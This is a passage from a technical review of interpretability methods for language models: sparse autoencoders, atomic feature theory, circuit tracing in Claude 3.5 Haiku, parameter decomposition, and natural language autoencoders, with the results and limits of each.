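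Agreement between runs doesn't prove that there is a fixed list of features either, because it depends on the training method. A dictionary with an L1 penalty and 62 active latents had 0.3% unstable latents and explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK dictionary with 64 active latents had 9.8% unstable latents and explained 89%. Perhaps the L1 penalty more strongly favors some directions over others that reconstruct the activations equally well.

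A control experiment suggests that agreement between dictionaries also reflects something in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Descriptions of the latents from this random model could still score highly, so recurrence across dictionaries is stronger evidence of a real feature than a plausible description.

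Dictionaries also need far more training text to find the same latents than to preserve the model's predictions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. The dictionaries trained on less text preserved the model's predictions almost as well. But by Paulo and Belrose's test, one type of dictionary for Gemma-2-2B shared only 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty shared 28% and 47%.

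These figures may make the method look better than it is. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index in both dictionaries (latent 2782 with latent 2782, and 1507 with 1507). That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, which would make the dictionaries agree more. The researchers also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data eventually converge, but the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique, which is the point in dispute.

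### Curved features

Some features may have no natural division. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, ages, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the curve.

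A dictionary can represent a curve with a few latents that together span the space it lies in, or with many latents that are each active on a short stretch, which is called tiling. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained dictionaries mix the two, with many redundant latents. They argue that this explains why dictionaries trained with different seeds learn different latents, since a curve can be tiled equally well in many ways.

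Tiling could also stop wide dictionaries from finding rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing $N$ latents among features. The $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it $n$ latents reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. Each new latent goes where it lowers the average loss most. Adding another latent to tile a very common curve can lower that loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

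The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents yield only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents tiled that curve. If real dictionaries behaved like this, making them wider would be very unlikely to reveal Olah's coffee shops.

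They probably don't, at least not to this extent. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions. But real features vary in strength, so their points lie at different distances from the centre. When they added this variation, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Tiling should also leave many latents with nearly parallel neighbours, but they found few such latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries.

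Their estimate of $\alpha$ seems to contain an error. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, the frequency of latents falls roughly as rank to the power of $-0.57$ to $-0.74$, and they infer an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their notation the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the dictionaries would be in the harmless regime. They do warn that absorption and tiling could distort these frequencies.

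### What an optimal dictionary must look like

The sparsity argument for absorption is part of a more general theory. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming that the activations are built from features. The theory covers dictionaries with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder.

The main condition concerns what the other latents do while a given latent is inactive. For two latents $d$ and $j$ that are both inactive on at least one token, it reduces to

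$$1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{\text{tokens with } z_d = 0} \frac{z_j}{\bar z_j},$$

where $\theta_{dj}$ is the angle between their directions, $z_j$ is the strength of latent $j$ on a token, and $\bar z_j$ is its average strength over all tokens. In words, $j$ must sometimes be active without $d$, and strongly enough compared with its average. The more their directions differ, the stronger this activity has to be.

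The condition comes from comparing the benefit and the drawback of a small change to two features. Suppose training lowers $d$'s strength by a small amount $\varepsilon z_j$ on every token and tilts $j$'s direction towards $d$'s so that the reconstruction stays the same. The average strength of $d$ falls by $\varepsilon \bar z_j$, and that of $j$ rises by $\varepsilon \bar z_j \cos\theta_{dj}$ because its direction has become longer, so the L1 penalty falls by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon \bar z_j(1-\cos\theta_{dj})$.

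The obstacle is any token where $j$ is active and $d$ isn't, because $d$ would have to become negative there. Training can avoid that by raising $d$ by a constant on every token and correcting for it in the bias, but this increases the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the largest such $z_j$. The original pair is stable only if this increase is at least as large as the saving.

Suppose $d$ is a latent for dogs and $j$ is one for labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so $j$ is never active without $d$, and the right-hand side is zero. The condition then holds only if the two latents have the same direction, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both.

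Splitting (one latent for each breed) and absorption (a dog latent that is inactive on labradors) both avoid the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive, which usually satisfies the condition. This happens even if the model itself has separate features for dogs and labradors, so neither splitting nor a missing "dog" latent is evidence that the model lacks the broad feature.

Dorrell derives a similar condition for the reconstruction error. A feature can stay in the error if it varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is inactive, and a stronger sparsity penalty lets more features stay. But a "labrador" feature can't stay if the dictionary has a dog latent, because training would tilt that latent towards it, even if the two directions started out perpendicular. The error of an optimal dictionary should therefore contain mostly features that occur independently of its latents.

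### One latent for every ray

The same theory implies that features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. An L1 penalty favours one latent for a combination of two features over a separate latent for each, so in a wide enough dictionary every activation can have its own latent.

Activations can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray, meaning in the same direction from the dictionary's bias vector. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, the dictionary used only four, one for each arm. A language model's activations are unlikely to line up this way. They could lie on nearly as many rays as there are tokens in the sample, so the length of the feature list would depend on the size of the sample.

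### Testing a dictionary on other layers and other text

Dorrell checked the condition on a dictionary of 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained on English web text. Among about 3,700 frequently active latents, which form 14 million ordered pairs, there were no violations. Dorrell then applied the same dictionary, unchanged, to other layers:

| Layer | Variance unexplained | Pairs violating the condition |
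|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

The number of violations increases towards the earlier layers. Layer 10 has by far the worst reconstruction but only three violations, so the number of violations doesn't simply rise with reconstruction error.

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responded to French loan words, which are rare in English text. On French Wikipedia it was active on many tokens, including every one that activated a grammatical latent for words such as "as" and "like", just as "dog" applies to every labrador.

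A dictionary meets the condition because certain latents occur without certain others in its training text. Text less like the training text has different patterns of co-occurrence, and a dictionary trained on it would have learned different latents. An SAE's list of features therefore depends on both the model and the SAE's training text.

However, the test is easy to pass. If a latent has an average strength of 0.01 and is active only once without the other, at strength 1, the right-hand side of the condition is 100, while the left-hand side is always at most 2. Finding no violations at layer 8 is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary was close to optimal, and the failures elsewhere are more informative.

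### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue that this instability is consistent with a fixed list of features. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model's representation of any text is exactly a weighted sum of directions from a list of $M$. No weight is negative, and at most $K$ are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different combinations of $K$ features never give the same vector. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms.

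Their uniqueness theorem assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with varied strengths. Under that assumption, every exact dictionary needs at least $K$ latents on some text, and one with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$. For example, if a model had a million atoms and used 50 at a time, an exact dictionary with one latent fewer than a million would need at least 100 on some texts. An exact dictionary with $M$ latents and at most $K$ active must consist of the atoms, in some order. The theorem doesn't rule out other exact dictionaries with more than $M$ latents.

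None of this shows that atoms exist, and real dictionaries are too small and too inexact for the theorem to apply. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a recovery principle for dictionaries with only $m$ latents, fewer than $M$. If such a dictionary uses the right $K$ and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, it contains every atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

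with the atoms ranked by frequency and $C$ a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. An atom is safe if it is common enough compared with everything that doesn't fit.

This guarantee is weak. Suppose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with $p_i = c/i$, and a dictionary has 10 million latents for a billion atoms. The sum on the right is about $4.6c$, but the most common atom has frequency $c$, so even with $C = 1$ the principle would not guarantee the recovery of any atom. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the principle guarantees, so a stronger version may be provable.

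The principle leads to three predictions. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both. A large enough dictionary should have latents for both broad features and the narrower ones within them, whereas Dorrell's theory implies the opposite.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly so that search systems can compare texts. They trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million texts, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the width increased.

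In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, about 70% had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries (73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron), again using a cosine similarity of 0.7. For three of the Gemini dictionaries, the team also trained another with a different seed:

| Width | Matched in every larger dictionary | Matched in the same width with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 92% |
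| 4,096 | 73% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 54% |

At a width of 32,768, nearly as many latents went unmatched when only the seed changed as when a match was required in both wider dictionaries. The theory can accommodate this if wide dictionaries include rare atoms that any given run may miss. Common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, which supports this explanation. But almost half of the latents in the widest dictionary in the table still depend on chance.

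To test the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as one that drew on Wikipedia and one that didn't. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched. In most comparisons, about 0% of the principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) matched, and the highest figure was 15%. Sparse latents therefore depend less on the particular text than principal components do, but at least 41% of them failed to match in every comparison.

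The third prediction produced the most surprising result. The team looked for latents that detect words beginning with "a", then measured how often the best one was active on words with various second letters:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The broad latent developed large gaps as the dictionary grew, but these later closed. At the largest width, the dictionary also had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as".

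Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available to a family of features. For example, a family might have a broad feature, "pet", and two narrower ones, "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best choice is to cover all pets. With two, the best choice is one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, each feature can have its own. Absorption would then be a problem in medium-sized dictionaries.

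The vanishing and returning also depended on sparsity, and the dip went away when the researchers allowed 128 active latents at every width. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, and that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries probably had too strong a sparsity penalty. Across word prefixes, cities and species, single latents matched the known categories best at the two largest widths.

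### Why the theories disagree about width

Much of the conflict comes from how each theory treats sparsity. Dorrell's dictionaries are trained with a penalty on total activation strength, so adding a latent for a common combination always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues' dictionaries allow a fixed number of active latents, $K$, and using fewer has no benefit. If $K$ is right, "dog" and "labrador" can both be active without any added penalty, and once every atom has a latent, widening the dictionary brings no further improvement.

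That last step requires activations to be exact sums of at most $K$ features. If they also contain noise, or anything else that a few directions can't represent, there is always some error left for a new latent to reduce, and the list has no natural end under either kind of sparsity. The error floors in GPT-4 and Gemma 2 suggest this is the case, although imperfect training could account for part of them.

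Curved features are compatible with the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues found that small sets of ordinary latents reproduced the curves for dates and colours, and they argue that features which tend to occur together can produce such shapes. It is harder to determine whether the model uses the curve or the atoms as its basic unit, but moving along the curve in Llama has a smooth effect, which is some evidence for the curve.

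Nobody knows the right $K$ for a language model, and it may differ from one token to the next. In the embedding experiments, it was chosen largely by convention. Persistence changed noticeably when some of the smaller dictionaries were replaced with ones that had 128 active latents. At a width of 4,096, it fell from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

It is also unclear how far results from embedding models apply to models that generate text. An embedding summarises a finished passage, but residual-stream activations also have to carry the information that later layers use, including some that has little to do with meaning. For instance, some latents in Dorrell's GPT-2 dictionary were active almost only near the start of a passage. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

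The two kinds of model look similar in seed dependence. The average of 75% for GPT-2, at a width of 16,384, falls between the Gemini figures for 4,096 and 32,768. The return of broad latents is much more doubtful. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries for Gemma 2, up to the widths they tested, with no sign that it eventually went away. Those dictionaries may have allowed too few active latents, as the atomic theory would suggest. Training much wider dictionaries on Gemma's residual stream, and allowing more active latents as the width grows, could show whether the "starts with S" latent becomes active again on "short".

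## Unexplained steps in the circuit graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Even a complete and stable list of latents wouldn't show how latents at one layer influence those at the next. To study this, researchers draw a graph of a computation, with latents as nodes and their influences on each other as edges.

### Error nodes

A graph made only of latents doesn't fully reproduce the original model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) kept the missing part by giving each reconstruction error its own node. An error node can influence later nodes just as a latent can, but nobody knows what it represents.

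They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. The SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. They then studied how the model matches verbs to subjects. For example, given "The teacher" and "The teachers", they estimated how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if a single node took its value from the other phrase. Nodes with a large effect went into the circuit.

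Researchers tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to preserve most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. But the small circuits included error nodes, each of which is a whole vector that could contain many features. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

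The errors weren't enough for the task on their own either. When Marks and colleagues removed a few important nodes but kept all the errors, the model could no longer choose the right verb. So the latents they found were necessary for this task but not sufficient.

### Replacing the MLPs

SAE latents work poorly as nodes in a circuit graph because the nonlinear MLP between two layers makes it hard to tell how much each earlier latent contributed to a later one. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

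If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents there have strengths

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),$$

and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Letting each latent write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a transcoder limited to one layer at a time produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents, each amplifying the one before. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into latents at the first layer.

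The team trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

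A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP and runs attention as usual. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text, which contains many tokens that are easy to predict.

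Each layer of the replacement model works from inputs that earlier layers have already distorted. As an illustration only, suppose a computation has 30 steps and each independently keeps 95% of what it receives. The share left at the end is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21,$$

or about 21%. Keeping half would take 97.7% at every step. Real layers aren't independent, and the residual stream can carry information past a layer that the transcoder imitates badly, so the true loss could be much smaller. But the calculation shows why a respectable score at each layer doesn't guarantee a good replacement for the whole model.

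### Freezing one prompt

Because the replacement model departs from the original so often, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. At every layer and token, they then correct the copy by adding the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves to each token from each earlier one, and the normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run.

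The copy's output matches the original's exactly only because the team added back whatever the transcoder missed. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder always output zero, because error nodes would then supply the entire output of every MLP.

Freezing also makes the direct influence of one latent on another linear. Before the threshold applies, the input to latent $t$ is a plain sum,

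$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

over earlier latents, the tokens of the prompt and error nodes, where $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a latent has an input of 10, for example, 6 might come from other latents, 1 from tokens and 3 from errors. The graph can trace the 6 further back, but the 3 has no earlier history, because error nodes receive no inputs.

A copy that matches the original exactly on one prompt may still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the 18-layer model by making the same small change to the copy and the original and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

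The cross-layer design may lead to unfaithful shortcuts. A sparsity penalty often favours one latent that writes to many layers over a chain of latents that each write to one, whether or not the original model uses the chain. In the Copenhagen example, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforced each other over several layers in the one-layer-at-a-time graph. The cross-layer graph can't show this reinforcement, even if it happens in the original model.

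### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph runs through latents using two scores, which both treat influence as something that divides among a node's inputs. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the inputs of each node to add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix $A$, the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

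$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that travels from the prompt's tokens entirely through latents. The rest begins at error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

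For example, suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and that latent gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is $0.80 \times 0.75 = 60\%$. The latent's influence on the output is 0.8, so the completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 78\%.$$

The published scores for one prompt in the 18-layer model are very close to these. They are scores for a single graph and not averages:

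| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One layer at a time | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large gap in replacement scores is probably due to path length. On a different prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the other. If each step preserved a fraction of the influence equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$.

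A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it before reading it. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges. If the pruned nodes count as errors, the completeness score falls, as it did for a prompt about an invented acronym:

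| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph that a person can read in one sitting therefore leaves out a good deal that the transcoder did capture.

Both scores count information that moves between tokens along a frozen attention pattern as fully explained, even when the interesting question is why the model attended to a particular token. They also count every latent as fully explained, whether or not anyone understands it.

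### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could have worked out the state first or memorised an association between the two cities.

Researchers grouped latents with similar roles by hand and found evidence that the model used a two-step route from Dallas to Austin alongside a more direct one. In the two-step route, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, while "capital" latents activated latents that promote saying the name of a capital. Together these promoted "Austin".

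They then tested the two-step route in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku output something other than a capital. In the most persuasive test, they suppressed the "Texas" latents and switched on "California" latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku produced "Sacramento".

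The graph accounts for different parts of this computation in different ways:

| Part of the computation | How the graph accounts for it |
|---|---|
| Dallas leads to Texas | Labelled latents, supported by suppression |
| "Capital" leads to "say a capital" | Labelled latents, supported by suppression |
| Texas and "say a capital" lead to Austin | Labelled latents, supported by the California swap |
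| Information moves from "Dallas" to the last token | Frozen attention, which shows what moved but not why |
| MLP output that the transcoder misses | Error nodes, with no label and no inputs |
| Many weaker latents and edges | Removed by pruning |

The researchers usually fix attention during the experiments that test a graph, so the direct effect of one latent on the next is nearly guaranteed to agree with the graph and is weak support for it. The evidence comes mainly from the effects further along, especially the change in Haiku's answer.

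Ameisen and colleagues also had to push latents to negative values, because setting them to zero often wasn't enough to change the output. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms. For example, if some of Haiku's information about Texas is in the error nodes, switching off the "Texas" latents would leave that information in place.

There is good evidence that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt, but the graph leaves much of how the model reaches its answer unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

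### Prompts without a useful graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are the successes. They made this judgement without a formal criterion and say it is hard to quantify. The prompts also weren't a random sample of Haiku's work, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of the model's behaviour the method could explain.

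One common cause of unexplained steps is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. For example, when a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found that word. Researchers already knew how from much smaller models, where an attention head attends to a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In a July 2025 note, Olah at Anthropic described such a head in terms of features. The head turns a feature for seeing X into one for saying X, while a separate part of it matches the current token against features for "the previous token was X".

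The omission is more serious for multiple-choice questions, where the central step is identifying the correct answer. When Haiku chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the token "B" and to a latent active after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers searched manually and found three latents that seemed to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at how attention used them.

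Error nodes can also hide nearly all of a computation. In one test, a user asked in scrambled capitals and spelling for a program to steal passwords, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had presumably been trained on little text of this kind. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways, so the graphs may be least complete on some of the most important prompts.

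A latent can also matter because it is inactive. Haiku has latents that promote saying it can't answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them, so a graph of active latents omits them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which required some idea of what to look for.

Finally, a labelled node may not do what its label suggests. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic described two latents that seemed to represent green. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing the other did not. The second latent instead affected colour codes in computer files. The researchers assembled ten groups of similar-looking latents and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the one in each group that would change the model's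 answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 using the standard descriptions. Adding information about which later latents each one influences improved the score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

### Cheaper graphs and better accounting

Compute is not the main obstacle, at least for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 chip. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

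Large graphs still require a lot of memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential latents for each prompt. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates connections between SAE latents by sparse regression, which avoids intervening on latents one by one.

Such shortcuts create a second kind of gap, because the graph omits some latents that the dictionary contains. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, gives these omissions their own nodes, separate from those for reconstruction error. The distinction is useful because more computing time can fill in the omitted latents but can't recover what the transcoder never learned.

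A dictionary with higher reconstruction error can still produce a better graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured completeness and replacement on 300 conversations of two to six turns. A dictionary designed to represent whole turns did better than an ordinary one whose latents the researchers combined over each turn afterwards, although its reconstruction error on individual tokens was slightly higher (0.167 versus 0.162).

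Attention is harder to add. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each token. With 235 active latents per token, a pair of tokens could involve about 55,000 pairs of latents, and several attention heads may each contribute part of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues considered this one of the most important problems for future work. One alternative is to decompose the model's weights, because attention layers and MLPs both consist largely of weight matrices. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan and colleagues (2026) replace all of a model's attention and MLP matrices with sparse factors, although they have to fine-tune the factors before the full replacement works well.

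### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for a model's mechanisms in its weights. For example, Apollo Research, a safety lab that worked on an early version, says a model might store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. Ideally, one part of the decomposition would contain only that fact, and removing it would not change the model's responses to prompts about other things.

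*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach cheaper, but its applications were mostly to toy models, along with a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

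Each part $u_c v_c^{\top}$ reads from one direction and writes to another. The last term, $\Delta$, is whatever the parts leave out, so the sum is always exact.

A second network estimates which parts the model needs for each token. Training then removes the unneeded parts, completely or partially, in many combinations. It penalises any change this causes in the output. Removing all the unneeded parts at once would be too easy a test, because their effects could cancel out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the most damaging combinations, which earlier versions of the method didn't do.

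They split 24 matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of 38,912 possible parts, about 10,000 stayed in use, and the model needed 205 of them on an average token. The table gives the model's performance without $\Delta$, including the share of its training compute at which the original model had the same loss:

| Parts used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
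| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When only the parts that matter on each token are used, the loss rises by 0.23, making the model as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 26% more equally likely tokens. In terms of training compute, this is similar to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. But their dictionary replaced one layer of a far larger model, while this decomposition replaces nearly all of a very small one.

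The estimates of which parts are unneeded are also only approximate. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of parts to remove, the divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so removing supposedly unneeded parts could completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that total resistance to such attacks wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but they accept that the decomposition isn't robust to attacks this strong.

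They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs in the same model. When each method was trained in its usual way, theirs harmed the model's predictions less for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched, although their method still performed better when the test differed from the training.

The clearest improvement over the Haiku graphs is in explaining attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found parts, often spread over several heads, that help determine which tokens the model attends to. One pair detects "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". The Haiku graphs would have treated the resulting attention pattern as given.

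In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. They may be right, but their model has less than 1% as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B.

### Why an exact sum is not enough

A decomposition can add up perfectly and explain nothing. One could call the entire model a single part, for example. Restricting the parts to simple ones doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the same matrix can have several simple decompositions:

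$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first version handles two coordinates separately, and the second handles their sum and their difference. Both are exact, so only the model's behaviour can show which one, if either, matches its mechanisms, which is why the method depends so heavily on the removal tests. $\Delta$ makes the total exact by including whatever the other parts miss, as error nodes do in the Haiku graphs.

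Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some parts contributed to two unrelated computations, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty to discourage this but aren't confident it is the best choice.

Even if every part had one clear function, the parts would still interact through the model's nonlinear steps. Suppose two parts send 3 and −2 to a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero. Together they produce an output of 1, but separately they produce 3 and 0. The parts' effects therefore don't add up, even though their weights add up exactly. To learn how the parts work together, Bushnaq and colleagues still had to trace circuits for particular behaviours, such as choosing between "his" and "her" or closing a bracket.

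## Describing Claude's activations in words, and how much the words leave out

Dictionaries and weight decompositions produce long lists of parts that someone then has to name. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 put activations into words directly. Natural language autoencoders, published in May, describe an activation in a few short paragraphs of English. The Jacobian lens, published in July, ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model output. The two methods explain very different shares of the variance, but that share is a poor guide to what each method reveals.

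### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder is like an SAE with text in place of its latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the vector for a word would normally go. It then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.

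The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description without seeing the activation and outputs a guess at the original vector. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the description, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The team scales every activation to length 1, so the text only has to convey its direction.

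The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

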